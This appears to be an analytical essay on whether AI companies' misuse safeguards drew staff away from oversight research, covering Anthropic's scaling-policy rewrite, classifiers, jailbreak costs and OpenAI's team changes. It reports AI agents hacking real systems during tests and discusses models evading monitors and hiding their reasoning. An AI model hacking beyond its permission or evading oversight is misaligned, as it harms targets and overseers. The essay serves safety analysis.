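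Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he points to hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe. Benton also says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, which would leave oversight research short of people even if no company had built classifiers.

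Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons development and biological misuse. Only one of them, a case of illicit copying, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. The heavier safeguards on those models may have worked, but Fable was available to the public for only part of the period, and the company can report only the misuse it detected.

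This makes dismissing misalignment as speculation harder to justify now than it was in 2025. It doesn't settle which danger is bigger, because the critic's claim is about catastrophes that have not happened.

Stein-Perlman adds that everyone will notice misuse becoming serious before it becomes catastrophic, and that companies can stop offering their models widely if they have to. This argument works fairly well for cybercrime, where many smaller attacks are likely to come before a very large one. It works badly for a pandemic, because the first successful attack could itself be the catastrophe, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo it. This is the kind of high-stakes failure that Christiano's division sets apart, and it is the best reason to take misuse seriously even if it is unlikely.

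### Whether misuse is nearly solved

The critic has strong support on this point. By early 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against help with weapons cost little to run, and red-teamers rarely got past them. Research on misalignment had no comparably clear success. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was well placed to know, and the admission was against his employer's interest.

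However, "nearly solved" applied best to a narrow set of questions about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers looked for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user is told, according to the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). A filter for anything related to biology catches far more innocent people than a filter for help with making a pathogen, but Anthropic presumably did not trust the narrower filter with a model this strong. The classifiers may need little computing, but because of them biologists and security professionals get a worse model.

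Orr had named cybersecurity as the area where legitimate work was extremely hard to tell from attacks. A better classifier may not fix this, because the difference often depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. Establishing this takes account checks and vetted access, which need staff.

The problem could also become harder as models improve. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's forum post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* agreed that the best near-term answer was layers of defence, such as filtered training data, input and output classifiers, monitoring and identity checks, but wondered what developers would do about models that exceed human experts in areas related to weapons. Anthropic relies on rapid patches on the assumption that a would-be attacker needs help for weeks or months, but a stronger model might give the same help in a few answers.

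### Open weights and stolen weights

The critic estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Most later estimates are at or below the short end of that range. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 3 months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Neither specifically measured how much the models could help with biological weapons.

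By the critic's own estimate, open models would have matched the general ability of Opus 4, released in May 2025, by May 2026 at the latest. An attacker who wants help at that level no longer needs to get past Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers still matter for newer models, but if open models lag by three months, the protection lasts only three months for each advance. That delay has little value unless governments or other companies use it to prepare.

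In a different forum discussion, Orr said he thinks that developers of open models keep up largely by distilling the leading closed ones. If so, a company whose distilled model is five months behind depends on having a leader to copy, unlike one that trained its model independently. Anthropic now treats distillation as a form of misuse, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect it. If they work, safeguards on a company's own service could lengthen the lag that the critic treated as fixed. Orr was discussing what would happen if the leaders paused, and he acknowledged that copiers might respond by learning to solve the hard problems themselves. Open models were only about three months behind in December 2026, so defences against distillation had not yet produced a long lead.

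Stein-Perlman also expects thieves to steal powerful models by default. Anthropic says its security protects the weights against organised criminals, and he thinks that would be enough for the models of 2025 if true. But he points out that the company's standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The exclusion may cover many employees, and an outsider could hack one of their accounts. Anthropic added it just before it had to meet the standard, and he presumes this was because it couldn't meet the old one. He thinks future models will need protection against governments, and that no company is on track to provide it in time.

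This part of the criticism has held up best, though it is mainly an argument for hiring security staff.

### Whether other companies copy Anthropic

Orr answered that good safeguards at Anthropic can push rivals to improve theirs, an effect Anthropic calls a "race to the top". He said that Anthropic's actions had "meaningfully influenced" him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing the research behind its safeguards, because that would make them easy for other companies to adopt. The reply was "We certainly plan to!", and in January 2026 the company's researchers published the design of their cheaper classifiers.

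In August 2025 Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI had published a plan built around classifiers, Google DeepMind used them but disclosed almost nothing about them, and xAI claimed to have "filters" without explaining what they were. This fits Orr's account, but the companies could also have arrived at classifiers separately, since all four were facing similar biology results at about the same time and classifiers are an obvious answer.

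Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, is more doubtful. In a letter to former colleagues, he argued that Anthropic's example may do little to influence its rivals unless the labs trust each other and cooperate, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He was writing about safety standards in general, which are harder to copy than a published classifier design.

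In the illustration above, if every company adopted equally good safeguards because of Anthropic's work, those safeguards could remove 10% of total risk instead of 2.5%. An engineer who invents a probe that needs less compute may help several companies, because others can adopt the method, while an engineer who keeps Claude's probes running helps only Anthropic. Orr was hiring for both kinds of work, and the critic's objection is much stronger against the second.

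### Transfer to misaligned models

Another commenter said the main case for working on safeguards is that it may help against misaligned models. The methods could carry over, and so could the politics, which presumably means the experience of getting a company to adopt and live with such protections. The commenter had no strong view about how much carries over, but thought it reasonable to believe that a thoughtful person on the safeguards team could do about as much against misalignment as someone on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if they tried to develop safeguards that work against both misuse and misalignment.

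An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a strategy called "putting up bumpers", after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. The company would assume that it might build a misaligned model by accident, and set up many largely independent ways of noticing this early and correcting course. One is monitoring a model after its release. Anthropic's safeguards staff already do similar monitoring to catch misuse. Their software summarises individual interactions, then examines the summaries together for behaviour that seems harmful only in aggregate. This might also catch a misaligned model that spread its bad behaviour over many harmless-looking steps.

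Even modest transfer would change the illustration a good deal. If safeguards work at Anthropic were a tenth as effective against misalignment as against misuse, it could remove another

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%

of the total risk, nearly doubling its value, because misalignment makes up so much more of the risk on the critic's own assumptions. Anyone who agrees with the critic about everything else should therefore care a lot about how much transfers.

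In the four Claude incidents, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is standard in such tests. With the safeguards on, the classifiers might have blocked the attacks, but they would probably have blocked the authorised exercise too. The classifiers detect hacking, and the models' mistake was to hack real targets while supposedly working in a simulation. To catch that, a monitor needs information about what the model had permission to do. The infrastructure for reading every conversation would still work, but somebody would have to define misaligned behaviour separately.

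Misuse and misalignment also differ in who is trying to evade the safeguards. In misuse, the attacker is a user, who has limited control over the model's internal activity, so the developer can use that activity as evidence. A misaligned model might itself try to avoid detection, and it might know a great deal about how the monitors work. Stein-Perlman is particularly worried that models a company uses internally could subvert its safeguards. Orr's team was hiring to protect conversations with customers, so its classifiers would help with this only if Anthropic also ran them, or something like them, on its own use of Claude.

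The commenter who made the case for transfer still advised people worried about misalignment to prefer the alignment science team, or other work aimed more directly at the problem, unless they had a strong comparative advantage in safeguards or a particularly exciting project. Orr wrote that he "100%" endorsed working on alignment, so he and his critics disagreed less than it might seem. A machine-learning engineer with years of experience in abuse detection and none in alignment fits both Orr's advertisement and the commenter's exception for comparative advantage. Someone who could do good oversight research probably should have ignored the advertisement, unless they had a specific plan for making safeguards work against misaligned models.

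### Sharma's resignation

Sharma, the head of safeguards research, left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had moved from studying sycophancy to building classifiers, so his reasons for leaving could have been valuable evidence on whether safeguards hiring diverted researchers from other work. His resignation letter, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), contains no complaint about safeguards hiring, the scaling policy or neglected oversight research.

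He says he achieved what he wanted at the company. He feels lucky to have worked on the defences against bioterrorism, on understanding sycophancy, and on one of the first AI safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). He is especially proud of his efforts on internal transparency and of a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human". He warns of peril from several connected crises, of which AI is only one, and he wants to work in a way that fits his integrity more fully. He hopes to write, do more facilitation and coaching, and perhaps take a poetry degree.

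Newspapers quoted Sharma's line about pressures to "set aside what matters most", which comes from a passage on how hard it is to let values govern actions. He had seen this difficulty in himself, in the organisation and in wider society. A footnote refers to two internal documents where he discussed the pressures in more detail, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. One title mentions internal transparency and accountability, the other mentions planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds", and neither is about staffing.

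The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* places Sharma's resignation alongside Anthropic's fundraising and defence work, and presents his letter as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma may think so, but he mentions neither money nor defence contracts in the letter, and he praises his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions.

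In another footnote, Sharma recalls reading a poem to Sam Bowman and to colleagues named Euan and Monte on an Alignment Science Team retreat in August 2024. Euan is presumably Euan Ong, who worked on the classifiers with Sharma and Bowman. The project therefore probably began inside Anthropic's alignment team, months before the company set up a separate group for it. Sharma does not say what he or Ong would have worked on otherwise.

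## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic replaced the policy that had led to his work on classifiers. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from 24 February 2026, kept the protections already running on Claude but withdrew most of the company's promises about stronger models. If those promises were driving the safeguards work, the work should have slowed after the change.

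### Plans and recommendations

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, and to pause if it couldn't. For each level of danger, the 2026 version separates the protections Anthropic plans to have regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

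The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations is small for today's models. For a model that could help a novice make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers, and it expects this to satisfy the industry-wide recommendation. The gap is much wider for a model that could help an expert team cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic plans to extend protections of about ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, but it recommends that the industry be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

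Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that one company can't make the industry safe. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could be unable to show that a model was either safe or dangerous, as with Opus 4 and biology, which gave it a weak case for asking governments or rivals to act.

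Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception, as Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 no longer implies that Anthropic would pause at all. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

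Anthropic's removal of one capability threshold bears directly on oversight research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with the wrong goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that the level was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it liked. It removed the threshold two weeks later. The only remaining threshold for automated AI research is much higher and applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

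The biology threshold had created jobs for people who build classifiers. The entry-level researcher threshold might have created jobs for people who work on misalignment, but Anthropic removed it before deciding that any model had crossed it. The company still published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 adds a category for sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic promises to describe that risk and its monitoring regularly. The policy now recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage, although Anthropic expects to be able to do so itself.

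### The Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. The first, from February 2026, also examined the company's security controls and deployment safeguards. The second, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and revealed that Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to.

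Anthropic must have outsiders review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. As of May, they covered security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The table compares the safeguards and alignment goals, including a finished report on data retention that Anthropic wrote to find ways to improve its safeguards.

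| | Safeguards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the bug bounty combined; investigate attacks automatically; report on data retention | Uphold Claude's constitution: keep the public text current, check training data against it, and assess the models' behaviour |
| Target dates | 1 January 2027 for jailbreak-finding and investigations; 1 April 2026 for the report | 1 October 2026 |
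| Outcome by 19 October 2026 | Jailbreak-finding and the report finished early; investigations still open | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Goals remaining | One | None |

For the jailbreak goal, Anthropic built an automated attacker and tested it on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions from the bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty hunters had weeks or months. Such a tool helps a company find its weak spots and may reduce the number of red-teamers it needs, but a malicious user with a strong enough model could presumably build something similar.

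Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It kept the constitution public and up to date and used interpretability in its assessments of new models, but it tested its arguments for the models' safety less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The check could only find violations that Claude could detect, so the data may have been clean or the violations may have been too subtle for Claude. Telling these possibilities apart is a central problem in oversight research.

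In October, Anthropic (2026) retired the alignment goal and said it wanted to think about which goals work best for alignment. That left one safeguards goal and no alignment goal. This could mean that safeguards had priority for staff, though Anthropic didn't give a staff shortage as a reason. The safeguards goal was also easier to measure. Anthropic can count whether it finds more jailbreaks than bounty hunters do, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model's character matches a document. Anthropic also kept a goal, due on 1 January 2027, to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by employees or models. It classes that goal as "cross-cutting", but much of it is oversight.

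### Karnofsky's case against rigid requirements

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for the change since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". Burdensome requirements that achieve little can divert safety-minded employees, who do much of the work these policies create, from their most important work to compliance. People who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its spirit, and others at the company may come to dislike safety work in general.

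Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Many people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, so declaring that a model had reached that point could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track, but he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

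Karnofsky counts the jailbreak classifiers as a partial success, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort spent on them. The policy pushed Anthropic to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights unnoticed. He thinks this was a pretty good bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull security improvements that would protect the company more generally.

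People inside Anthropic also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others aimed for a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the new controls. Preparation for the next level, ASL-4, lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Its goals were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. Karnofsky compares this to running, where aiming for a personal record produces a better time than aiming for a world record, and concludes that requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

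Karnofsky doesn't mention oversight research in this argument. When he asks whether effort could have gone somewhere better, he compares protections with each other, weighing strong jailbreak resistance on a few topics against weaker resistance on many, or guarding weights against general security. He comes closest in a footnote about what else the classifier researchers might have done. His argument would apply to oversight researchers, who are safety-minded and can build classifiers, but it only suggests how oversight research could lose effort to safeguards, not that it did. He was also defending a change he had pushed for, which gave his employer more freedom.

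He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He thinks the threat of a pause mattered much less. If he is right, dropping that threat should have had little effect on safeguards work.

Anthropic has already used the flexibility he wanted from the Roadmap. In May it delayed a project on extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September to free people and money for broader security improvements, which it said would do more for safety. A binding deadline would have made it harder to delay the project for this reason, but also to delay one merely because it was inconvenient.

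### How much the classifiers hinder an attacker

The longest reply to Karnofsky came from the commenter who estimated that about ten hours of work would jailbreak any current model. Others in the thread call him Oli and Habryka, so he is presumably Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Since making a biological weapon takes far longer than ten hours, he thinks jailbreak resistance makes no substantial difference to a serious attacker, and that Karnofsky shouldn't list it as a success. If he's right, the researchers who built the classifiers gave up other work for very little benefit.

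Other commenters disputed the estimate. One pointed out that a well-known example Habryka relied on concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. Someone from the team that found it agreed and apologised for the confusion. That team later got past the biology filters, but this took around 40 hours, and the hole was patched after they reported it. Others noted that an attacker who sends many failed attempts is easier to catch, and that a novice may not recognise a plausible wrong answer. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong.

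The figures matter less than how often an attacker has to start again. Suppose someone needs help for six months, Anthropic finds and fixes their jailbreak every week, and each new one takes 40 hours. They would spend

26 × 40 = 1,040 hours

on jailbreaks, which is a full-time job for the whole period. At ten hours each it would take 260 hours, a nuisance but a manageable one. If Anthropic never notices the first jailbreak, the cost is 40 hours or ten, and Habryka's conclusion is right either way. The weekly fix is an assumption, but it shows why the argument turns on monitoring more than on the strength of the classifiers.

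### The charge of a broken promise

Habryka's bigger complaint was about trust. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He quoted an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger had insisted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the text stated them clearly, and that he had always said the policy's value depended on its becoming regulation. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages and then, a week later, uses a clause allowing it to change the promise.

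Karnofsky says a unilateral pause was never a core goal of these policies, and the escape clauses are consistent with that. But he concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Although the company had reserved the right to change the policy, it let people rely on it as if it were fixed. According to Habryka, some of them made strategic mistakes as a result, assuming that AI companies could keep their weights safe from China because Anthropic had committed to doing so.

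Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the new policy leaves Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about which models it will release, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument but judges for itself whether the argument is good.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, then became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. They remain worried that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still assesses its own work.

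They suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. This proposal is the most relevant to diversion, because a published minimum for alignment work would let outsiders see whether safeguards were taking people from it, which they can't see from the current documents. Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules would apply, since a company could meet the minimum by reclassifying staff. But an auditor could check a headcount more easily than most of what is in a Risk Report.

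In October, Mowshowitz (2026) made a broader criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calling Anthropic a frustrating company whose safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to anyone who believes that the problems of AI safety are hard but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he expects things to look grim for everyone. That possibility strengthens the case for oversight research, because better misuse classifiers would not solve such problems.

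### Sixty per cent of the field

Habryka also estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into developing evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the if-then commitments that depended on them. He called this a huge waste of resources, arguing that no government adopted such commitments and that the companies that tried them came to regret it. He would have preferred people to press governments directly to slow AI down.

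He gave no count, but said that almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic, and that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 centred on the RSP. If, say, 80% of Anthropic's safety staff did such work, they would account for 40 of the 60 percentage points, and two-fifths of the field outside Anthropic would have to work on commitments to make up the rest. That's possible, but only with a very broad definition of working on commitments. Karnofsky replied that the RSP gave much of this work an organising framework, but that the work would have made sense without it. He added that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments, and that most safety researchers work on neither.

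Evaluators measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they generally don't build classifiers. If Habryka's estimate is even half right, the thresholds may have drawn more people into evaluations than into safeguards, and counting only safeguards staff would miss most of the effect on staffing.

A senior member of METR, one of the evaluation groups he named, disagreed about METR's share. The thread calls her Beth, so she is presumably Beth Barnes, its founder. She said that only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter named fourteen METR staff with a background in the field. Barnes replied that many of them had come from grant-making, policy work or university, or had never held a full-time technical safety job. The other commenter still thought her original claim was an overstatement. They disagreed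 partly because she was counting experienced technical researchers, while her critic also included people who would probably have done something else useful for safety.

Barnes contrasted METR with Anthropic and named 30 people at Anthropic who had several years' experience in technical safety elsewhere, though she expected to be wrong about a couple. Her list includes Jan Leike, Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez, who supervised the classifier project, as well as Dave Orr. This is good evidence that Anthropic has concentrated a scarce kind of researcher, but not that these researchers stopped doing oversight research, since someone like Leike can do it at Anthropic as well as anywhere else.

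### Safeguards after the rewrite

Cybersecurity is a better test than biology of whether Anthropic's safeguards depend on a policy requirement. Anthropic still promises to maintain its biology safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under active assessment. If Anthropic built safeguards only where its policy required them, one would expect it to have done less in cybersecurity.

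In June 2026 Anthropic released the same new model in two forms. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offered a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes the limits on Fable's users as unprecedented. The two-tier release also requires Anthropic to decide who counts as trusted, which takes dedicated staff.

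Anthropic also changed how long it keeps customers' data. It had promised many business customers that it would not keep their data, but misuse is harder to detect without it. In May it began a major project to improve retention for certain future models. It did not make this a Roadmap goal because it thought internal processes would create enough pressure. The consultancy Forrester's guide to the release, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), treats retention as one of the main issues for business customers.

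By August, cyber was affecting most of Anthropic's safety work even though the policy had no threshold for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, identifies cyber as the biggest reason for changes since the previous one. It affected the misalignment rating, model monitoring, defences against distillation, data retention and weight security. The immediate cause was a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5, with internet access and no safeguards, took potentially harmful actions. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the same biological safeguards and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

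So the work on safeguards grew after the requirement loosened, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account. The old threshold may still be much of the reason. By 2026 Anthropic had a safeguards team, a way of generating training data, and probes that take little compute, and adapting these to hacking was far easier than building them for biology had been. But the cyber safeguards show that powerful models and embarrassing incidents can prompt this work without a written threshold. It is harder to say whether the work took more people, since Anthropic's models now do some of it. Neither the Roadmap nor the policy gives a count of the company's safeguards staff.

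### The interpretability team changes direction

The clearest change in research priorities, announced on 3 December 2026, was in interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and explain fully how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside some basic science.

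Lindsey's reasons concern misaligned models rather than users trying to build weapons. Developers can often spot a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but newer models increasingly solve tasks without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has more incidents to investigate, including the Claude models' attacks on real systems during security tests. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written output may not reveal.

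There was also a scientific reason. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is showing promise. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its production monitors, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the diversion story, in which a weapons threshold pulls researchers away from oversight. Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards overseeing models already in use, and its stated reasons include neither a capability threshold nor the RSP. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), so the change probably has more to do with the state of the science and the models than with anything specific to Anthropic's policy.

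Any loss would be in long-term research. An explanation that takes five years to work out may be more valuable than a monitor that is ready next summer, particularly if future models learn to evade monitors. But anyone who expects AI to automate much of AI research by 2027, which Anthropic thinks is plausible, has good reason to prefer the monitor.

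## OpenAI in 2024: one safety team ended while another grew

OpenAI adopted capability thresholds in December 2023 and closed its main oversight research team five months later. By the end of 2024, the team guarding its released models had more than 80 people. These changes make OpenAI seem to fit the diversion story better than Anthropic does, but the people who left complained about other things, and the threshold work was losing people too.

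### Three teams for three kinds of danger

Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023, and by December the company had given up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, a short news item based on reporting by The Information.

Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who led one of the three teams, explained the division in a talk that month, *Preparedness @ OpenAl* (Madry, 2023). He placed the teams on a spectrum. At one end, Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's own models. At the other, Superalignment dealt with "bad AIs doing bad things to people", so oversight research belonged there. Madry's team, Preparedness, worked on the risks in between. It measured what malicious people could do with AI, forecast how that would change, and developed procedures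 for containing it.

Of the three, only Preparedness was built around thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model was rated High in biology if it could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, create a known threat, or help an expert develop a new one. A model rated High needed safeguards before release.

From December 2023, OpenAI's framework allowed Preparedness to call on Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and other teams for recommended safeguards. Work on a capability threshold could therefore take up oversight researchers' time. OpenAI has not published how often Preparedness used this procedure.

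### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with a four-year deadline and with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike in charge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the goal as building an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then running it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest of the work. The team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, to study how models behave on tasks nobody can check, and to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests caught them.

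In 2023, OpenAI moved researchers from its previous alignment team and from elsewhere in the company to Superalignment to do oversight research. It also invited machine-learning experts with no background in alignment to apply.

The plan depended on compute, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The amount was fixed by what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as OpenAI bought more. The pledge also had no schedule. According to one source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody told the team whether to expect the same amount each year or very little until the fourth.

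Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. It then owed 20 units by mid-2027, which is 5 a year if spread evenly. Superalignment lasted about ten months, so its share would have been

5 × 10/12 ≈ 4.2 units.

If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the last year, the team might have been due less than one unit. Kahn's six sources all say the team never received anything close to 20%, but that alone doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise. The same sources say managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. This is stronger evidence, because a company that meant to catch up later could still have granted some of those requests.

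### Why Superalignment ended

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

Leike publicly explained his resignation, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that its research was getting harder.

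Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike and said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. According to the sources, Superalignment thereby lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team lost out on chips at a company busy with products, and nobody in Kahn's article says that the chips went to misuse classifiers.

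Leike's posts, quoted by Silicon Republic, offer more direct evidence. He listed areas where he thought OpenAI should spend much more effort, including security, monitoring, preparedness and adversarial robustness (making models resist deliberate attacks) as well as superalignment. The first four are most of what a company needs to meet a capability threshold. If threshold work had been taking resources from his team, Leike is unlikely to have listed it among the things OpenAI was neglecting.

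### From about 30 people to about 16

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that he estimated about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and no longer worked there, so he presumably based the figure on memory and on friends who stayed. However, the named departures roughly match his estimate. Goldman lists eight people who left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, and counting Kokotajlo himself brings the total to 11 of the roughly 14 departures his estimate implies.

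The estimate is less useful as a count of oversight researchers because Kokotajlo's category was broader. One of the eight is Todor Markov, presumably the "Todor" whom Madry pointed out among his Preparedness hires in a December 2023 talk. If so, the 30 included people who worked on thresholds, and some of them left as well. Kokotajlo also grouped the two kinds of work together when he said that people focused on "AGI safety and preparedness" were being increasingly marginalised.

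Preparedness also lost its leader. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning, as Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, recounts. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. A company that was stripping oversight research to get ready for its thresholds would have been unlikely to take the head of the threshold team and put him on capabilities. (OpenAI reorganised Preparedness again in 2025.)

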